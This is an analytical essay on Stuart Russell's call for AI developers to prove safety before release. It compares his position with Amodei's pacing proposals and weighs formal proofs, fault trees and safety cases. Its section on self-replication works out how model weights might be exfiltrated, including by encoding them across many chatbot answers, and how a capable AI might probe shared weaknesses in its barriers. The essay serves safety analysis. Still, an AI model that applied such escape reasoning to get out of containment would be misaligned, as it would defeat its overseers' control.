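Russell's answer is that companies can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe. According to InternetUA, he added in his Guardian article that humanity has the right to stop a technology that becomes unacceptably dangerous, even after companies have invested trillions of dollars in it. This argument accepts the objection more than it refutes it. It is persuasive for systems that might escape human control, because a limit on risk would mean little if it were lifted whenever developers couldn't meet it. It is much less persuasive for a modest chatbot that can defame someone but poses no risk of a takeover.

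The Science paper avoids that difficulty by being narrower and stricter. Cohen and colleagues proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, since no test could show such agents to be safe. Russell has openly endorsed a ban on those agents. For other systems, a regulator could apply the strictest requirements only above some threshold of capability or computing power, which would leave most existing products on sale.

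Russell also disputes that regulation must hold technology back. His example is electricity, which caused frequent fires and electrocutions when it first came into homes. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to certify electrical products, and he thinks electricity would have spread much less easily without it. This history only partly supports his case for proof before release, because certification made electricity more acceptable but arrived after the fires, when people were already using it.

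Nobody knows how long a ban on the most capable systems would last. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and, because the American lead is far shorter than that, probably an agreement with China.

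If only one country adopted Russell's rule, it could keep unproven foreign systems off its market but could not stop other countries from building them. If one of those systems escaped human control, the rule would do little to protect that country. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise says that the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, especially internationally, and expresses more hope for domestic regulation.

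### The exchange with Amodei

In September 2026 Amodei took a different approach to AI safety and proposed slowing AI's progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He wanted outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each leading company, and common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress across democratic countries. He then wanted to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. Pacing would not halt model training, and he compared it to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows the race without ending it.

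Russell objected to the comparison in the Guardian. On InternetUA's account, he argued that the standard of safety cannot depend on how much time a slowdown provides. A new aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He likened the alternative to Boeing launching a new aircraft every year in the hope that each would be tested in time. He had been comparing AI to an untested plane since at least September 2023, when *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023) covered his remarks.

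Russell's and Amodei's positions still overlap. Russell noted that Amodei's essay also calls for models at a given level of capability to have certificates showing that they meet defined safety criteria, which he considered close to his own proposal. In June, Amodei had already compared AI regulation to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration. He wanted mandatory third-party testing of powerful models for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wanted the government to be able to block their release.

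They still seem to differ over what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model if it determines from the testing that the model presents unacceptable risks. Russell would block the model unless the developer has shown that the risks are acceptable. So if the testers cannot tell, the model could apparently be released under Amodei's proposal but not under Russell's. But Amodei also says in the same essay that governments should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which is closer to Russell's rule.

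One clear advantage of pacing is that it applies while a company is still developing a model. Requiring a certificate for release doesn't stop a system from escaping during training, or a company from using it internally to build a stronger one. Russell is particularly worried about AI that improves itself, so he has reason to want approval before some training runs as well as before release.

Amodei went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the general pace of development. He still rejected a pause, and wrote that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI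 will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei did promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

That promise leaves the judgement to the company. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, had objected to this kind of arrangement in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He granted that Amodei was right about the commercial race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Russell's rule would require Anthropic to persuade a regulator that its model was safe before releasing it, however confident the company was.

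## Whether developers could supply the proof

What a company would have to hand the regulator depends on what counts as proof, and Russell has used the word for several kinds of evidence. For a red line against self-replication, they might look like this:

| Kind of evidence | What the developer submits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A derivation, which a computer can check, that nothing the system does can put a copy on an outside machine | It holds only if the mathematical description of the machines is accurate |
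| Fault tree analysis | A probability of escape, calculated from the failure rates of the firewall, the monitor and other barriers | The barriers may fail together |
| Statistical bound | An upper limit on the rate of copying, from many trials without a failure | Real use may differ from the trials |
| Safety case | A written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, which may draw on all the other kinds | Much depends on the reviewer's judgement |

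In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell moved between these standards. He said that if engineers built systems to be safe by construction, "we don't have to do any testing". A few minutes later he imagined an aviation regulator who wanted proof of safety "with very high probability", which a fault tree could provide.

### What a calculation of risk can show

Russell often models the requirement on nuclear power, where a plant's operator calculates the probability of a meltdown. Such a proof sets out its assumptions, which a regulator can then question.

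Suppose a reactor melts down only if two barriers fail in the same year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing that year. If the failures are independent, the chance of a meltdown is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million, which is also Russell's yearly ceiling for losing control of AI. But suppose 1% of failures have a cause that disables both barriers, such as a flood. The chance of a meltdown from a shared cause is then 1% × 1/10,000, or 1 in a million, which makes a meltdown about 100 times more likely than if the failures were independent. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators at once.

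Regulators therefore don't rely on the final number alone. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) describes safety requirements that combine an acceptable failure rate with defence in depth, such as a rule that no single fault may lead to a catastrophe.

Fault trees are attractive for AI because they need much less testing. About 30,000 trials of each barrier without a failure would support the figure of 1 in 10,000, while testing the whole system directly against Russell's ceiling would take about 300 million. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Russell co-wrote, suggests using several different models to detect malicious inputs and multiplying their failure rates. But the assumption that the failures are independent is much harder to defend here than in a power station, because models trained on similar text may miss the same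 inputs. Unlike a flood, a hacker would also search for a weakness common to both barriers, and so might a capable AI system trying to escape.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, adopted a looser standard. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Russell signed, asks developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross red lines. It accepts "rigorous empirical evaluations" as well as quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs, so good test results might be enough. But one of its red lines forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about the other red lines, and tests alone could hardly show that a system lacks this ability.

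### Designs that might allow a proof

In July 2023 Russell told the Senate about four lines of research into AI that is safe by design. One concerns systems that learn human preferences. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, but Russell's own work is on assistance games, mathematical models in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without being sure what they are.

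Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proved a simple result of this kind in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017). A machine is considering an action but doesn't know *U*, the action's value to a person. It can act, which is worth E[*U*] on average; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or wait and let the person decide. If the person allows the action only when *U* is positive, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting or switching off. The machine therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. If *U* is equally likely to be +20 or −10, for example, acting is worth 5 on average and waiting is worth 10.

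The proof assumes that the person judges the action correctly. It also concerns an ideal machine that solves the game, and nobody knows how to show that a large trained network behaves like such a machine. Russell said in 2024 that his field had working assistants in the video game Minecraft but was not ready to offer a replacement for ChatGPT.

Another possibility is a formal oracle, an AI whose only job is to choose the next valid step in a mathematical derivation. Russell thinks this would be reasonably easy to prove safe because it could only produce true consequences of what people gave it, though a true answer might still help someone design a weapon. He sees it as a fallback if the alternatives were shutting AI down or losing control. He also hopes for "well-founded" AI, which engineers would assemble from parts they understand so that they could work out the properties of the whole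 system, as they do for a reactor.

The remaining line of research is formal methods, an established branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct. Russell's favourite example is proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program must never read memory outside its own area. The programmer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The computer works out from the program what the proof must establish, checks each step, and runs the program only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is quick, and the owner does not have to trust the programmer.

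Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would extend this to most of the digital world. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they propose hardware and operating systems that run only proof-carrying code, along with "provable contracts", secure chips that would let a drone or a chemical synthesiser act only when the action met a formal specification. They also suggest that a neural network could write an ordinary program, with a proof, to do a job in its place, so that nobody would have to prove anything about the network itself. This cleverly avoids the opacity of neural networks, but it works only for skills that somebody can turn into a program, and nobody has done that for a language model's conversational ability.

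"Guaranteed safe AI" is the term that Dalrymple and colleagues use for a broader family of approaches with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Where engineers are unsure, it should err towards including more possible effects.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, ideally after some public deliberation about how much risk to accept.
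- The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a guarantee that others can audit.

The guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of violations, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes reliable as the verifier does more computation. It need not prove that violations are impossible.

### Trying it on self-replication

A specification against self-replication might require that only machines on an approved list ever store the system's weights, the numbers set during training. This is stricter than a ban on running copies, but easier to check.

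The world model would then describe the servers, the operating system and every connection to the outside. People are harder to model, because the system might persuade a contractor to help it. Engineers could avoid predicting what the contractor would do by assuming that the network may output anything and that whoever receives the output may do anything with it.

The verifier must then show that the weights cannot get out. Suppose they take up a terabyte and the only outgoing connection carries at most 10 megabytes a day. Sending them would take 100,000 days, or about 270 years. Proving that the software enforces this limit would not require understanding the neural network. Similar proofs already exist for ordinary software. In 2009, a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification.

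The argument fails for a popular chatbot. A billion conversations a day, at two kilobytes each, add up to two terabytes, enough to carry the weights out twice a day if somebody collected and reassembled the pieces. The developer would have to assume that nobody could do this, or show that the network would not encode its weights in its answers, and showing that requires knowledge of the network.

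A developer could probably come close to a proof for a model that it keeps on a few closely guarded machines. It couldn't use the same method for advice on biological weapons, because a dangerous answer may be only a few kilobytes long and a firewall may be unable to distinguish it from other text.

### Objections to the whole idea

Andrew Dickson, in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024), argues that proofs are about symbols and can't give strong guarantees about the physical world. He says the threats that worry people most involve human bodies and societies, which are far too complex to model precisely. Even a perfect model, he argues, would need data about starting conditions that nobody can collect.

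The strongest objection is that a proof's assumptions may not hold in practice, and it applies even to computers. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could alter parts of a computer's memory that it had no permission to change, by reading neighbouring parts very rapidly. A valid proof that assumed memory keeps its contents would not have prevented the attack.

Engineers can respond by making pessimistic assumptions in the world model, as with the contractor, or by working in areas they understand well. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took the second approach with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed. It set out to combine AI with mathematical models of particular domains, such as electricity grids. Success would be valuable, but an electricity grid is far easier to model than everything a general-purpose assistant might affect.

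Specifying harm is difficult too. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to formalise in general, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning them from data. Russell avoids much of this problem by naming acts instead of harms. But if the only practical definition of dangerous weapons advice is whatever a trained classifier flags, the specification is itself a neural network whose errors nobody fully understands.

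The size of large language models is another obstacle to proof. In a 2017 paper on a verification tool called Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of 300-neuron networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so all known methods have enormous running times in the worst cases. By 2022, an annual competition for such tools included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, still far fewer than a large language model has. The difference in what must be proved is even greater than the difference in size, since the competing tools only had to determine whether small changes to an image's pixels could change its label, not whether a system was safe to release.

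Jason Gross and colleagues report a more promising result in "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024). They studied 151 tiny networks, built like language models, that had learned to pick the largest number from a short list. The researchers could write shorter proofs about a network's accuracy when they understood how it worked, so progress in interpretability should help with proof. However, small approximation errors built up through the calculation and weakened the guarantees, and this problem would probably be worse in a larger network.

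Some critics say that computer science rules the project out. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues made an argument of this kind in "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" (2021), based on Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The same reasoning applies to self-replication. For any program *P*, one can write a new program that runs *P* and then copies itself. If *P* never copies anything, the new program replicates only if *P* stops. A perfect checker for self-replication would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

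But a regulator doesn't need a checker that gives the right answer about every program. It can approve only the programs that come with a valid proof, even if that means rejecting some safe ones. Engineers can still design systems so that a proof exists. The impossibility result is the weakest of these objections, and the size of the networks is a much more serious obstacle.

Russell has little sympathy for developers who say the proof is too hard to supply. At the July 2023 hearing, he anticipated their argument that language models have no notion of truth and are only trying to help. "This is no excuse," he said, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). In his 2024 talk, he said the companies had created the problem by choosing a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements. He compared them to an aviation industry that bred giant birds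 to carry passengers, then complained when the regulator noticed that the birds ate the passengers.

This is a persuasive argument about who should bear the burden of proof, but it gives no reason to think that a safer technology would be as capable, or that anyone could build it soon. In Russell's analogy, aeroplanes could replace the birds because they already existed.

### What AI-written proofs change

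The labor needed for proof is falling fast. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, which is one reason few companies verify their software this way. AI can now do much of this kind of work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model ("OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...", Retraction Watch, October 2026). "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (Xena Project, November 2026) reports that about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. OpenAI withdrew the three preprints over a sign error, which is a kind of mistake Lean is good at catching.

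A regulator could accept a Lean proof from a model it did not trust, as with proof-carrying code. This helps Russell's case considerably, because if a company can state precisely what its containment software must do, AI may be able to find the proof in days instead of years.

Mathematicians, though, usually begin with a precise statement. The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in the same release, was stated in 2002. Nobody has written an equally precise statement of "this assistant will never help a terrorist", and Lean cannot check whether a world model describes the world well. AI could also draft the world model and the specification, but people would have to check both, since a mistake or a deliberate loophole in either could make a valid proof worthless.

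### Safety cases

AI companies have begun to adopt a weaker standard than proof, the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report that aerospace, nuclear and car companies have long used safety cases, and that leading AI developers now include them in their safety policies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and the company's board or a regulator uses it to decide.

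*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that a developer could make for a model's safety. For self-replication, the simplest is that the model could not copy itself even if it tried. If it could, the developer can argue that its controls would stop the attempt, or that the model can be trusted not to make one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible. Developers can no longer use the first argument once models become capable enough, and the later arguments depend increasingly on knowing what a model would choose to do.

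OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), it also described a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. Covering internal use improves on a rule that applies only at release. But OpenAI adopted the policy voluntarily, and can presumably change it.

The history of safety cases also gives some reason for caution. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work largely as paperwork. An AI company that expects to release its model would be tempted to do the same.

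Safety cases are nevertheless probably the most that developers can currently offer for general-purpose models. A regulator could ask for more on the most serious red lines, such as a formal proof of the containment software and a fault tree that justifies every claim of independence.

### Systems whose developers ignore the rule

Russell conceded in his July 2023 testimony that his four lines of research did not address bad actors who deliberately deploy unsafe systems. He expected open-source AI to make such deployment more likely, and thought that policing the spread of software was essentially impossible.

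Russell proposed policing the hardware instead, because only a few companies make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. At first, a chip could check that an authorised producer had signed the software, as web browsers do. Later, it would run only proof-carrying code, which would need no licensing authority. To speed up the change, he suggested that software companies release new versions that run only on machines with these chips, to give users a reason to buy the machines.

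The signature is the more realistic of the two. If it covered a model's weights, anyone who stripped out the safety training would invalidate it, and the chip would not run the altered model. But harmless changes would also require a new signature, so the scheme would depend heavily on whoever issued the signatures.

The proof is much harder to produce. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, but it can run a safe model or a dangerous one, because the difference lies in the weights. A proof about the program alone would therefore be of little use, and a proof that covered the weights would face all the difficulties of verifying a large network. Chips already in use would also keep running without any check for years, and China, which now makes its own AI chips, would have to agree to build the checks into them.
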